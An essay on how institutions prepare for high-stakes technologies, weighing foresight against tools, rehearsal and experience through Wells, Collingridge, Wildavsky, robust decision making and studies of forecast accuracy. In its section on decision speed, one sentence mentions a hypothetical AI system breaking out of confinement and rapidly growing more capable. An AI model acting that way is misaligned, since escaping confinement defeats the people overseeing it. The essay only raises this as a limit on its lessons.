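# Preparing institutions for new high-stakes technologies: tools, rehearsal and experience versus foresight

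## Four ways to prepare for a new technology

Governments, regulators, hospitals and companies often have to prepare for a powerful technology before anyone knows what harm it might do. They have had to do this for nuclear power, genetic engineering and advanced artificial intelligence. They can pay analysts to forecast what the technology will do, buy or build equipment, run exercises, or hire people who have handled real emergencies. The money for all four usually comes from one budget, so spending more on one leaves less for the others.

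The purpose of this spending is preparedness, which is how well an institution can prevent, detect, limit and recover from harm. The number of plans an institution has written is a poor guide to its preparedness, because it may lack the means to carry them out, like a fire service without water.

### Foresight, tools, rehearsal and experience

A fire service makes a convenient example throughout. Suppose that households in its district start keeping large battery packs in their garages.

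Foresight is any attempt to know a technology's effects before they occur. It includes forecasts, scenarios, theoretical calculations and risk registers, which list possible harms and estimate how likely and how bad each one is. The fire service uses foresight when an analyst estimates how many of the packs will catch fire over the next five years. Tools are things that an institution builds before it needs them and can use at once. The fire service's tools include hoses, smoke alarms and the legal power to inspect a garage. In other fields, tools include diagnostic tests, vaccine platforms, checklists and monitoring systems.

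Rehearsal means practising a response before the event. It can be as cheap as a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through their decisions in an invented emergency, or as expensive as setting fire to a mock garage and having a crew put it out. Experience is what an institution has learned from handling real events, its own or others'. A crew that fought a battery fire last winter has more of it than a crew in the next county that only read the report. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, also count. For example, a crew can learn from a battery pack that overheated and then cooled down without hurting anyone.

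### Four questions inside foresight

Foresight has to deal with at least four questions: whether a harm will happen, when it will happen, what form it will take, and which response will work. A forecaster can get any one of these right without the others, so asking whether anyone saw the harm coming is too coarse. The fire service's analyst might be sure that some packs will burn, but have no idea whether the fires will give off poisonous gas or whether water will put them out.

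Risk analysts have long divided the problem in a similar way. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, an essay on probabilistic risk assessment (calculating the odds that a complex system will fail), follows a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick in defining an event by its scenario, likelihood and consequence. The four questions separate the date from the likelihood. They also add the response, because an official can know exactly what is coming and still buy the wrong equipment.

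The atomic bomb shows that a forecast can be more accurate about whether a technology will arrive than about when. Wells (1914) described a war with atomic bombs in his novel *The World Set Free*, some thirty years before anybody had one. He was right that such weapons would come, but his dates were mixed. The novel dates the discovery of atomic energy to 1933, as The Technium's *The Influence of Science Fiction on Science* notes, and the war to 1956, eleven years after Hiroshima. In a 1921 preface, Wells called himself "rather a slow prophet"; the war aeroplane had arrived about twenty years sooner than he had forecast. He said he was slow partly because he didn't want to shock sceptical readers and partly because he tended to hedge, which is a reason to be careful with any published date.

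Wells was badly wrong about the form of the weapon. In the novel's war chapter, available online as Owl Eyes' *Chapter the Second*, airmen drop lumps of an invented element, Carolinum, which bore into the ground and erupt there for weeks, months or years, releasing half of their remaining energy every seventeen days. Wells also thought that the explosive force would be no greater than that of a conventional high explosive, according to Gizmodo's *The Lawyer and the Scientist Who Predicted the Atomic Bomb in 1915*. He did foresee that radioactive matter would litter the bomb fields long afterwards. But a city that had used the novel for planning would have trained its crews to fence off slow-burning craters, training that would have been close to useless against a blast that flattens the centre in seconds.

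Wells's answer to the last question was no more accurate. In the novel, the disaster brings the world's rulers together to remake the political order and end war. Looking at the weak League of Nations that followed the First World War, Wells conceded in 1921 that his gathering of statesmen had "thus far remained a dream".

Wells's forecast still had effects. Ahmed recounts in *Was HG Wells the first to think of the atom bomb?* that the physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, and wanted to keep his patent on it secret because Wells had shown him what it would mean. In 1939 Szilard drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about German uranium, and the Manhattan Project followed. Wells's correct prediction that atomic bombs would come was enough to move Szilard, first towards secrecy and then towards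 building the weapon, but a civil defence planner would also have needed to know what form the bombs would take.

Form may be hard to predict in general. *Government Actions and Their Relation to Resilience in Healthcare* examined media releases from New South Wales and Ontario during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the early stages, officials were largely preparing for more of what they had seen before, with more patients, more of them critically ill, and more demand on the health system. The study suggests that people may be able to anticipate a future that differs from the past in quantity, but not necessarily one that differs in kind. Press releases from two governments are thin evidence for such a broad claim, but the claim fits the prediction made by Wells, who imagined an ordinary explosive that kept exploding for longer.

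### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of why foresight is lacking when it would be most useful. His book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) starts from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects, as set out in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996). People must know that the technology has or will have those effects, and they must be able to change it. The dilemma is that the two conditions seldom hold at the same time.

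The first half is a problem of information, because while a technology is young and easy to alter, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify altering it. The second half is a problem of power. Genus and Stirling quote the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Control gets harder because other technologies come to depend on the first one and have to be changed with it. People come to depend on it too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points to the constituencies that form around an established technology and have an interest in keeping it.

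Collingridge's own example was the car. He argued that in 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but could not have predicted air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the damage, but the car is very hard to change.

Officials in 1908 had a good grasp of the visible harm that cars were doing, which was dust, and of its likely remedies. Hansard (1908), the record of the British Parliament, has a House of Lords debate on the problem from that July. A Royal Commission had found that dust caused material damage and discomfort to people who used the roads or lived beside them, and had named three possible remedies: alter the structure of the car, treat the road surface, or regulate speed. Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905) printed a motoring official's view that dust was the chief cause of feeling against the motor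 car. The officials of 1908 did not yet know the chemistry of smog, which Arie Haagen-Smit worked out in Los Angeles in the 1950s. *Social Control of Technological Risks* draws the general lesson that a newly discovered mechanism of harm predicts difficulty and delay better than a new technology does.

Officials deciding what to fund need different tools for the two halves of the dilemma. Foresight is meant to address the lack of information. Some other tools address the lack of power. For example, a regulator that can already order a recall can act late more easily than one that must first ask for a new law. An institution's own experience supplies the best information, but it tends to arrive when change has become difficult. Collingridge concluded that people should prefer decisions they can easily correct, but Croy objects that recognising such decisions already takes some prediction.

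### Anticipation and resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described the same choice as one between anticipation and resilience. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his work, uses his wording to define anticipation as the effort to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. In 1988 he defined resilience as "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest", and to learn from them (quoted in Wiig, Aase and colleagues, 2020, *Defining the boundaries and operational concepts of resilience*).

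Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety*, argued that resilience is usually the better strategy, though he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter he wrote after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, Wildavsky (1979) calls the choice a matter of balance, arguing that people would need no resilience if they could foresee and remove every evil, but would overload their capacity to respond if they left everything to resilience. Governments strike a similar balance when they plan for floods or storms and decide how much to spend on defences and how much on dealing with the aftermath (Lodge, 2009).

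Wildavsky's distinction between anticipation and resilience cuts across the four ways of preparing. Banning a flammable cladding is anticipation. A hydrant is a form of resilience because it works on fires that nobody predicted, though someone had to expect fires of some kind before installing it.

### Why the four are hard to separate

The hydrant is one example of a larger difficulty, which is that the four ways overlap. "Anticipating risk depends on experience or theory," Wildavsky wrote in the same letter, and much foresight is based on past experience. The fire service's analyst estimates the risk from battery packs by counting earlier battery fires. If the estimate is alarming, the service buys gas detectors, so the forecast leads to a tool. An exercise requires foresight because somebody has to imagine the scenario, and a bad scenario trains the crew for the wrong fire. The exercise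 may also lead to a tool, as when the crew finds that the hose does not reach the back of the garage and the service buys a longer one. Tools can also supply experience, since alarm logs record near misses.

Researchers who study resilience in hospitals also describe ways of preparing that depend on one another. Wiig and colleagues summarise the work of the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who lists four abilities that an organisation needs: anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning. An organisation cannot respond properly to a new risk unless it monitors for it, and it cannot monitor without some idea of what to look for. *Persistent service even in disruptive times*, an introduction to the same field, holds that an organisation has to develop its capacity to respond before a surprise occurs, and that the more it can anticipate, the better it will respond.

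This makes "which has mattered most?" an ambiguous question. It could mean how much more harm an institution should expect if it spent nothing on one of the four, whether foresight, tools, rehearsal or experience. Foresight ranks very high in this sense, since a fire service that could not foresee fires at all would not buy hoses. The question could also mean how much the expected harm would fall if the institution spent one more pound on one of the four, starting from what it already has. Foresight could rank last in this second sense, because expecting buildings to burn costs almost nothing and every fire service already does it. An official deciding how to spend a budget needs the second answer. That answer also depends on the starting point, because another forecast is worth more to an institution that has the equipment to act on it.

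The credit a forecaster deserves for a successful tool depends on how specific a prediction the tool required. Installing a hydrant requires predicting only whether there will be fires. Developing an extinguishing agent for one type of battery requires predicting what form the fire will take and how to respond to it, so if the agent works, the forecaster deserves a good share of the credit.

### What would count as evidence

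The cleanest test would put two groups of institutions through the same emergency, with the groups alike except that one had spent more on one kind of preparation, such as rehearsal. It would then compare deaths, losses, and how long each group took to detect the problem and to recover. Counting plans, exercises or correct forecasts would not replace measuring these outcomes. Nobody can run this test with real catastrophes, so we have to rely on several kinds of partial evidence.

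Theoretical argument can establish that a problem exists and under what conditions it should matter, but not how often those conditions hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that forty years of cleaner air and safer flying refute the strongest form of Collingridge's dilemma, which implies that nobody can control any technology's harms.

Forecasts with dates and clear outcomes can be scored, and the scores measure quite well how accurately forecasters predict whether and when something will happen. They measure less well how accurately forecasters predict what form it will take, because a forecaster can only assign a probability to an outcome that somebody has already described. A useful forecast can also score badly. If the fire service warns residents about a brand of battery and they all throw it out, the predicted fires never happen and the forecast counts as a miss.

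Accident records can follow a technology for decades and show whether harm falls as operators gain practice, but it is hard to separate the effect of practice from that of the better equipment and stricter rules that arrived in the same years. The records are even less informative about rare disasters. If a plant has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, it has about a 74% chance of running for thirty years without one (0.99 to the power of 30). Even at 5% a year, the chance is about 21%, so thirty years without a catastrophe rules out little except extreme danger. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes this point about early genetic engineering and about particle colliders, where a few experts had feared a runaway catastrophe. The research went ahead and nothing terrible happened, which is consistent with either careful risk management or good luck.

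Randomised trials come closest to the clean test, because chance decides who gets the training or the checklist. But researchers can run them only on smaller harms that happen often enough to count, such as surgical complications. Whether the results carry over to an emergency that a hospital faces once in fifty years is a matter of judgement. The COVID-19 pandemic was a large-scale emergency that hit nearly every government at roughly the same time. But it was a single event, and governments differ in far more than how they prepared.

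Histories of earlier technologies can show who knew what, who acted, and in what order, which statistics cannot. But their conclusions depend heavily on which technologies the historian picks. The history of car exhaust, whose pollutants were familiar, suggests that control takes patience, whereas the history of chlorofluorocarbons (gases used in refrigeration and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer) suggests that it depends on someone discovering the chemistry in time. Reports of AI incidents are selective in a similar way, since they cover only what a company or an outsider noticed and chose to disclose. Exercises for AI emergencies show what officials decide when they are given the scenario, but not whether they would have recognised the emergency unaided.

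Institutions learn from the disasters they survive, and the records of real events contain only those disasters. When an institution might not survive even one failure, past experience and the statistics drawn from it offer little guidance beforehand, so officials have to rely on theory.

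## What theory says about predicting harm and learning from error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky argued that American policy on new chemicals and industrial processes demanded a guarantee against harm before anyone could try them. He called this "trial without error" and believed it made people less safe. His argument has three premises: most serious harms are surprises, guarding against every predicted harm uses up resources that people will need for the surprises, and people learn what is safe largely by trying things and correcting their mistakes. Each premise needs its own test, because someone could accept any one of them and reject the other two.

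### Are serious harms mostly surprises?

In *Aaron Wildavsky*, an interview with Phillips, Wildavsky said he had asked a variety of people and looked through a lot of literature to see whether anyone had predicted anything important in his lifetime, such as the computer revolution, nuclear warfare or feminism. He found no successes. He also cited AIDS, which he thought nobody had remotely expected.

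Nuclear warfare is a poor example of an unforeseen harm, since Wells had described atomic bombs in 1914 and Szilard was worrying about them by 1933. But Wildavsky required a forecast to do much more than name something that eventually appears. His chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience* says that resilience is the worse strategy only under strict conditions: "know what, know when, know how, know how much, act as indicated". If an official had an 80% chance of meeting each of the five conditions, and the chances were independent, she would have about a 33% chance of meeting them all (0.8^5). The real figure would probably be higher, because someone who understands how a harm works is also more likely to know the remedy, but the conditions are still demanding.

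The sociologist James Short (1990) explains in his review of the book, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. If people can do only one of these, he still wanted more resilience and less anticipation, because a misdirected precaution may do more harm than good.

The first premise is weakest for new technologies that do harm in familiar ways. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson points out that a new machine still takes in energy and materials and gives off waste, and that scientists can often work out where the waste will go and what it will do. He thinks most of the big successes in environmental, health and safety regulation over the previous forty years were of this kind. Climate change also fits the premise badly, because governments had the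 forecast and were slow to act on it. Scientists have known the basic mechanism for more than a century, and two or three decades before climate change reached the policy agenda, they had confirmed that it could matter.

That leaves two kinds of harm for which the premise looks strong. One is harm through a mechanism nobody has discovered yet, and the other is harm that depends on how people choose to use a technology, as with smartphones and driving safety. Parson expects both to become more common. He also names artificial intelligence among technologies defined so loosely that people argue about the label while the risks vary from one use to the next.

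Short also objects that the share of surprises isn't fixed. Many "new" hazards already existed before better science or closer monitoring revealed them. If people predict badly because they lack theory, basic research should improve their predictions, and Wildavsky's case for relying on trial and error weakens as the theory improves.

### What precaution costs

Wildavsky was worried about the burden of precaution at least a decade before the book. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) observe that the evils that actually appear are limited in number, while those that might appear are potentially limitless. A government that prepares for all of them may exhaust itself on things that never happen, but one that ignores them may be overwhelmed by an evil it could have avoided.

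He told Phillips that adding safety margins makes this worse. Engineers once estimated the maximum load on a bridge and multiplied it by ten or a hundred. Regulators, he complained, now add a margin at every step of an assessment that may have two hundred steps. If only ten of those steps double the estimate, the final figure is 1,024 times the best guess, and an official reading it cannot tell what the best guess was.

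Wildavsky wanted society to build up general resources that it could use against whatever went wrong. *Risk and Safety*, an article he wrote with his son Adam, lists these resources as organisational capacity, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication. Nobody could have stockpiled a remedy for AIDS, but a country with a strong biotechnology industry could start looking for one. Wildavsky summed up the importance of wealth as "richer is safer", and *Carrying the Fire* recounts his comparison of two earthquakes. The Los Angeles earthquake of 1971 killed few people, whereas a slightly smaller one in Managua, Nicaragua, the following year killed a great many.

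Money helps in an earthquake, but Los Angeles had spent some of its money on anticipation. California had been tightening its building rules since the Long Beach earthquake of 1933.

The same problem affects the historical death rates in Wildavsky and Wildavsky. Typhoid killed 26.7 of every 100,000 Americans a year at the start of the twentieth century and fewer than 0.1 by 1980. Cities achieved part of that drop by filtering and chlorinating their water, which is prevention. Wildavsky could fairly reply that he always allowed prevention in public health, where people knew the danger and what to do about it, but then a country's wealth can't be counted wholly as resilience. Short adds that health monitoring, which contributed to falling mortality, might never have happened if governments had been as inactive as Wildavsky seemed to prefer.

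Whether specific or general preparation is better depends on how likely the forecast is to be right. Suppose a fire service can spend its budget in one of two ways. Specific preparation, such as an extinguishing agent for one type of battery, prevents 90% of the loss if the forecast has named the right form of fire, and none of it otherwise. General preparation, such as extra crews and better radios, prevents 30% whatever form the fire takes. If *p* is the chance that the forecast is right, specific preparation prevents 0.9*p* of the loss on average, which is more than 0.3 only when *p* is above one in three. The service should therefore buy the special agent for one form of fire if there are two equally likely forms, but choose general preparation if there are four.

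This calculation leaves out what specific preparation does when the forecast is wrong. If the agent still removes 20% of the loss from other fires, the forecast needs to be right only about one time in seven. If using it on the wrong fire adds 10% to the loss, the forecast needs to be right 40% of the time. The calculation also omits the benefit of having extra crews to attend floods and road accidents in the meantime. Finally, it compares average losses, which may not be enough for a service that couldn't survive a total loss.

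But "whatever comes" overstates what general preparation can do. Lodge's *The Public Management of Risk* describes the London blackout of August 2003, when some hospitals had emergency generators but had not stored the diesel to run them. In the English floods of July 2007, flood barriers were plentiful, but some never arrived because the access roads were under water. Both failures involved general-purpose equipment that needed some specific foresight to work. Wildavsky's second premise is a good argument against preparing for everything, but a much weaker one against thinking through a few particular emergencies.

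### Finding safety by trial and error

The third premise starts from the observation that the same thing is often both safe and dangerous. Wildavsky's favourite example was chlorine, which forms a weak carcinogen in drinking water but protects people from worse diseases. A regulator who refused every carcinogen would have to refuse the chlorine. Wildavsky argued that because nobody can separate the good effects from the bad by inspection, society has to search for better combinations of the two over time, and that using things provides information society can't get otherwise.

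He added what he called the rule of sacrifice, which says that a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. A city gets better restaurants partly because bad ones close. If the city rescued every failing restaurant, each would be safer, but the restaurant trade as a whole would stop adapting. He found support in the work of the ecologist C. S. Holling, who observed that populations in harsh, variable climates absorb extremes better than populations used to stable ones. The analogy is limited because an animal population can lose half its members and still count as resilient, while a health ministry would not accept such losses among people.

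Wildavsky also argued from the overall record that, since society keeps getting safer even though new hazards keep arriving, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short thinks this goes too far, partly because so many of the hazards were old ones that scientists had only just found. The overall record could also be favourable even if a few technologies among many useful ones were very harmful, so an official can learn little from it about the next technology.

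Two of Short's other objections concern who learns from errors and who is harmed by them. Trial and error improves safety only if the people who make errors report them and act on them. Short notes that companies, governments and unions all have short-term interests that can discourage this, and that governments sometimes lie and conceal information. If a company hides a leak, other companies can't learn from it. Even when they do learn, the people who were hurt may not be the people who benefit. Wildavsky openly preferred to count benefits and harms in aggregate, so his theory does little to address the harm to someone living beside the plant where the error happened.

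Harremoës (2003), in *The Need to Account for Uncertainty in Public Decision Making*, contrasts trial and error, which relies on association, with design, which relies on understanding causes. An engineer who knows why a beam has held is better able to predict whether it will hold in a colder climate than a builder who knows only that it always has. Experience therefore seems more useful to an institution that also has some theory, which is roughly the point of Short's complaint about the book.

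### Errors that nobody can undo

The main objection to trial and error is that it assumes people will survive their errors and can learn from them. A restaurant that closes does no lasting damage to the restaurant trade, but if an experiment releases an organism that spreads and can't be recalled, there may be no second trial under the old conditions. Parson makes a similar point about pollution. Regulators have typically let a problem grow and then caught up with it, and he counts this as a success only where natural systems were resilient enough not to collapse suddenly in the meantime.

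Suppose an institution needs to make 20 errors before it learns to handle a technology safely. If each error has a 1% chance of being unrecoverable, the chance of recovering from all 20 is 0.99^20, or about 82%. If each has a 10% chance, this falls to 0.9^20, or about 12%. Trial and error is a reasonable bet for many purposes when the risk per error is 1%, but a terrible one when it is 10%.

The calculation treats the errors as independent and equally dangerous, which they rarely are. If the risk starts at 10% but learning from each error cuts the next one's risk by a fifth, the chance of getting through all 20 rises to about 60%. A company may also learn from near misses or from another company's failures, but a shared flaw could make many errors dangerous at once. The calculation also doesn't specify who is unable to recover. Other airlines may all learn from an error that bankrupts one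 of them, which is how the rule of sacrifice is meant to work. Wildavsky himself said that backups work only while the failure of one part is independent of the failure of the rest.

Wildavsky had conceded that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In his letter after Three Mile Island, he wrote that a strategy of resilience would still guard against some evils, but "only the most likely or most dangerous". He wanted energy to come from varied sources so that no single failure would be crippling, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry. With Weiner, he had written that when the slightest error might cause catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

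He also disagreed with people who wanted to go further and guard against every conceivable disaster. He argued that the expense drives out small producers and leaves a few large organisations using the same methods, so if something unexpected happens, it happens to all of them. He thought this kind of precaution could make a catastrophe more likely, because it increases reliance on each remaining part and uses up the resources needed for a response.

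I think the reply is right about blanket precaution, but it doesn't answer the objection. His conditions for choosing prevention concern whether people know what will happen, when, and what to do. They cover how bad the harm would be, and whether anyone could recover, only through "know how much". If officials strongly suspect that a technology could do permanent damage but can't say when or how, they should rely on resilience under his general rule, but guard against the most dangerous evils according to his letter. He never gave a principle for deciding between the two, and he admits in the letter that the principles for balancing anticipation and resilience are "not so evident".

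### Making errors smaller and easier to correct

Several writers have looked for a way to keep learning from error while limiting the harm one error can do. Collingridge's answer to his dilemma was to choose decisions that people can correct. A decision is easy to correct if a mistake can be found quickly, and if finding and undoing it cost little. For example, a town that leases ten small generators can return them after a bad winter, but a town that spends ten years building one large power station may not find out for a decade that it was a mistake, and by then it has nothing else to switch to.

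This gives an official something to do before she knows what the harm will be, which is an advantage over waiting for a forecast. But Croy has a good objection, that the official still needs some foresight to recognise a correctable decision, and it gets stronger when many people make the same decision. Each household could reverse its decision to buy a car, but once millions had bought cars and moved to suburbs they could reach only by car, the overall change was very hard to reverse.

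In *Averting Catastrophe*, Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse (1988) use the record of American regulation to ask why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophes in the United States despite some close calls, and whether the reason was luck or deliberate effort. Their five cases were toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA research (splicing genes from one organism into another), the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, as listed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Handbook of ways to cope with technological risks*.

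They gave much of the credit to deliberate effort. On their account, regulators had developed a more careful form of trial and error. Regulators began with strict precautions against the worst outcomes, so that early mistakes would stay small, and leaned towards caution while they were uncertain. They tested the most serious worries early instead of waiting for accidents to settle them, then tightened or relaxed the rules as results came in. In the illustration above, the initial precautions lower the chance that any one error is unrecoverable, and the early testing lowers the number of errors needed.

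The idea is stronger than the evidence for it, since a few decades without a disaster could result from either good management or luck. The record also looks better because it leaves out accidents abroad, such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands of people in India and came from a plant run by the subsidiary of an American company. Regulators can start with strict precautions only if they have some idea of what the worst outcome would look like, because a precaution that works against one danger may not work against another. Sealing a laboratory helps keep a microbe from escaping, for example, but doesn't prevent the misuse of a published paper.

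Parson asks what to do when waiting for better knowledge is too dangerous. He first suggests making risk assessment more speculative but still disciplined. Assessors would ask how people might want to use a new capability and try to estimate the limits of what could happen, without needing the level of proof scientists require to accept a result. He also suggests imposing some controls early, before anyone knows exactly which are needed, and giving regulators the power to loosen, tighten or redirect them later. These controls might include limits on research itself. Finally, he wants to give technically competent bodies more authority, including some say over what counts as the regulated technology.

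His example is the gene-editing kit, which hobbyists could already buy for about $200 when he was writing. Once thousands of people have such kits at home, a regulator can't realistically supervise them all. It can either act earlier in research and distribution or hope for the best.

Parson acknowledges that regulated companies would have less certainty and might have less recourse, and that power would shift from elected bodies to expert ones. He also relies on regulators loosening controls that turn out to be unnecessary, but controls, like technologies, can become entrenched, a difficulty he mentions less directly. An inspection agency has staff and a budget to protect, and companies that have already paid to comply may like that newcomers must do the same. Collingridge's problem of power may therefore apply to the controls as well as to the technology.

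### How quickly an institution can decide

All of these proposals assume that the institution can act before the harm is over. Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech discuss the time needed to act in *Hinges and crises* (2022), an essay for longtermists, people whose main concern is the long-run future of humanity. They suggest sorting actions by the length of the decision cycle, which is the time it takes to observe a situation, make sense of it, decide and act. Longtermists usually sort their work by subject, with pandemics in one group and AI in another, but crises in both groups can require the same knowledge, such as how a government passes emergency rules within days.

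The essay argues that longtermists had concentrated on work with a cycle of years or decades, such as basic research, books and building a community of researchers. It calls the skills needed to act within months, weeks or days "relatively undeveloped". A discussion below the essay gives the example of a decision that needs fifty people from five organisations to meet and agree. In a crisis that changes every few days, that decision will come too late, however good it is. Some of what makes faster decisions possible can be prepared in advance, such as a written policy proposal, a team of experts ready to advise, or a network of people who already know each other.

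Kulveit and Leech were arguing from their own experience of working on COVID-19, so their claim is informed testimony rather than measurement, and it covers only one community. Fire services and armies have long practised making decisions in minutes, so the claim shouldn't be taken to mean that nobody knows how. Kulveit and Leech limit their lessons to crises that unfold over weeks or years, are at least partly visible, and involve governments and the public. They say the lessons would be less useful if, for example, an AI system broke out of its confinement and became vastly more capable within hours.

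The value of a fast response depends on how quickly the harm grows. Suppose a harm doubles every 3.5 days, as infections might early in an epidemic. A delay of 14 days allows four doublings, so the harm is 16 times as large when the response begins. If the harm doubles once a year, the same delay makes it less than 3% larger, and an institution would do better to spend the two weeks checking its facts.

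The calculation assumes that harm keeps doubling, but an epidemic slows as people stay at home or become immune, so a late response may face less than 16 times the harm. It also assumes that the response is the same on day 14 as on day 0, though two weeks of evidence might show that the first plan was wrong. It leaves out the downsides of responding quickly to a false alarm. And if the delay comes from slow detection, training officials to decide faster would achieve very little, and the money should go to monitoring.

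### Choosing a plan without trusting one forecast

Officials often have to choose under deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method called robust decision making for such choices. The analyst starts with a plan and looks for futures in which it would fail, whereas in conventional analysis, the analyst predicts the most likely future and looks for the best plan for it.

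The analyst first lists the goals, the available plans and the assumptions that people disagree about, such as how fast a harm will spread or how well a remedy will work. A computer model then tests each plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of those assumptions. The analyst looks for what the combinations have in common when a plan does badly. A flood plan might work in every case except when the sea rises quickly and the pumps also fail. Officials can then change the plan, perhaps by adding a second power supply for the pumps, and test it again. They end up with a plan that performs acceptably across many futures, even if another plan would be better in the most likely future.

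The fire service's choice between specific and general preparation can serve as a very small example. The table shows the loss out of 100, using the figures from the first illustration and assuming that half the spending produces half the effect.

| Preparation | Loss if the forecast names the right form | Loss if it names the wrong form |
|---|---|---|
| Specific only | 10 | 100 |
| General only | 70 | 70 |
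| Half of each | 40 | 85 |

If the service can survive a loss of up to 75, only general preparation is acceptable in both futures. If it can survive a loss of 90, an even split is also acceptable, and does much better when the forecast is right. So choosing the robust plan requires first deciding how much loss is tolerable, which is a political judgement.

The choice also depends on what the official means by robust. Some analysts compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does than the best plan for the future that occurs. If the forecast is right, general preparation loses 70 and specific preparation loses 10, so general preparation has a regret of 60. Specific preparation has a regret of at most 30. An official who wants to limit regret would therefore reject general preparation, although it is the only plan that keeps the loss below 75 in both futures.

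Robust decision making still needs foresight, though a less demanding kind. People don't have to agree on how likely the wrong form of fire is, but someone has to think of it, because a model can't test a plan against a mechanism that nobody has put into it. If Wildavsky was right that the worst harms are the ones nobody imagines, a plan could pass thousands of tests and still fail.

For this reason, planners usually combine the chosen plan with signposts, which are observations they agree in advance will be reasons to change course. The fire service might start with general preparation and agree to buy a specialised agent once it has seen a certain number of fires of one type. It then only has to recognise the type of fire in time, rather than predict it. The agreement also spares officials an argument during an emergency about whether things are bad enough to act.

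However, the signpost has to come early enough for the purchase to matter. Suppose the number of fires doubles every 3.5 days and the agent takes 14 days to arrive. The number of fires would grow sixteenfold during the wait, so a service that can cope with sixteen at once would have to order the agent after the first fire, which could easily be a one-off.

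## How accurate technology forecasts have been

In the battery-fire example, buying a special extinguishing agent was better than general preparation only if the forecast had more than a one in three chance of being right about the form of fire. Several researchers have measured how often real technology forecasts come true, usually by waiting until the forecast date and asking experts what happened. The success rates they found range from 14% to 89%, and much of the difference comes from what each study counted as a success.

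### Whether the technology arrived

In 1967 the American strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that fewer than half had arrived on time. Eight experts graded each forecast on a five-point scale, and a forecast passed if its average grade was "Okay" or better.

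Muehlhauser (2016) graded technology forecasts in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, and about 45% passed. Forecasts of satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes and pervasive business use of computers got some of the best grades. Forecasts of human hibernation, cheap ground-based missile defence and mining with nuclear explosives got the worst.

A pass rate of 45% is low given how confident Kahn and Wiener were in their main list. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser takes this to mean odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%, which implies that they considered everything on the main list more than 83% likely. He concludes that they were hugely overconfident,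 though he grants that the book is ambiguous about how far it was trying to predict anything.

Military forecasters seem to have done much better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions, nearly all for 2020, from five sources of the 1990s. The sources included a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists then judged whether each technology existed. They counted a forecast as entirely true if someone in any technologically developed country had built and qualified a complete system, offered one for sale, or put one into use, even experimentally. They could give partial credit, for example when a system did only one of the two things the forecaster had described.

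The average score was 0.76. The share of correct forecasts is 81% if at least half credit counts as correct, and 89% if naming a still-promising direction of research is enough. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) restated the result for NATO's Defense College as "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined".

Their 2018 paper also cites a 1981 forecast about the next thirty years of mental health care. The forecasters predicted that nine developments would happen and nine would not, and got 13 of the 18 right. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

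Forecasters did best on information technology in both of the larger studies. Albright found that about 80% of the 1967 forecasts on computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts scored an average of 0.87 for sensing, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. Forecasts for weapons that fire at a visible target scored 0.50.

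Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so forecasters could extend a trend. Chipmakers may also have treated the trend as a target. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), quotes Gordon Moore, whose "law" predicted the growth in the number of components on a chip. He called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chipmaker knew that it would fall behind if it did not keep to the predicted rate. If he was right, forecasts about computing came true partly because an industry was working to make them true, which does not happen with forecasts of accidents.

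### Reasons to doubt the high scores

Kott and Perconti counted a technology as having arrived if one working system existed, even if no army had bought it. They had good reason to set such a low standard, because weapons purchases depend on wars and politics as well as on technology. But an officer planning for 2020 also needed to know which systems an enemy would have in large numbers.

Partial credit also raises the scores. If a forecast needs more than half credit to count as correct, the 81% falls to 73% (59 of 81 forecasts). The 89% is even less reliable because it includes systems that nobody had finished building.

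Vague wording made some forecasts hard to judge in both studies. Albright's judges disagreed most about vague items, such as new techniques for keeping fit. Kott and Perconti left out predictions that were too vague to judge, such as a "growing role of information", but their assessors still had to guess what some of the others meant. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available". As a result, the forecasters were judged on stronger claims than they had made, and the study can't show whether they knew which of their predictions were shaky.

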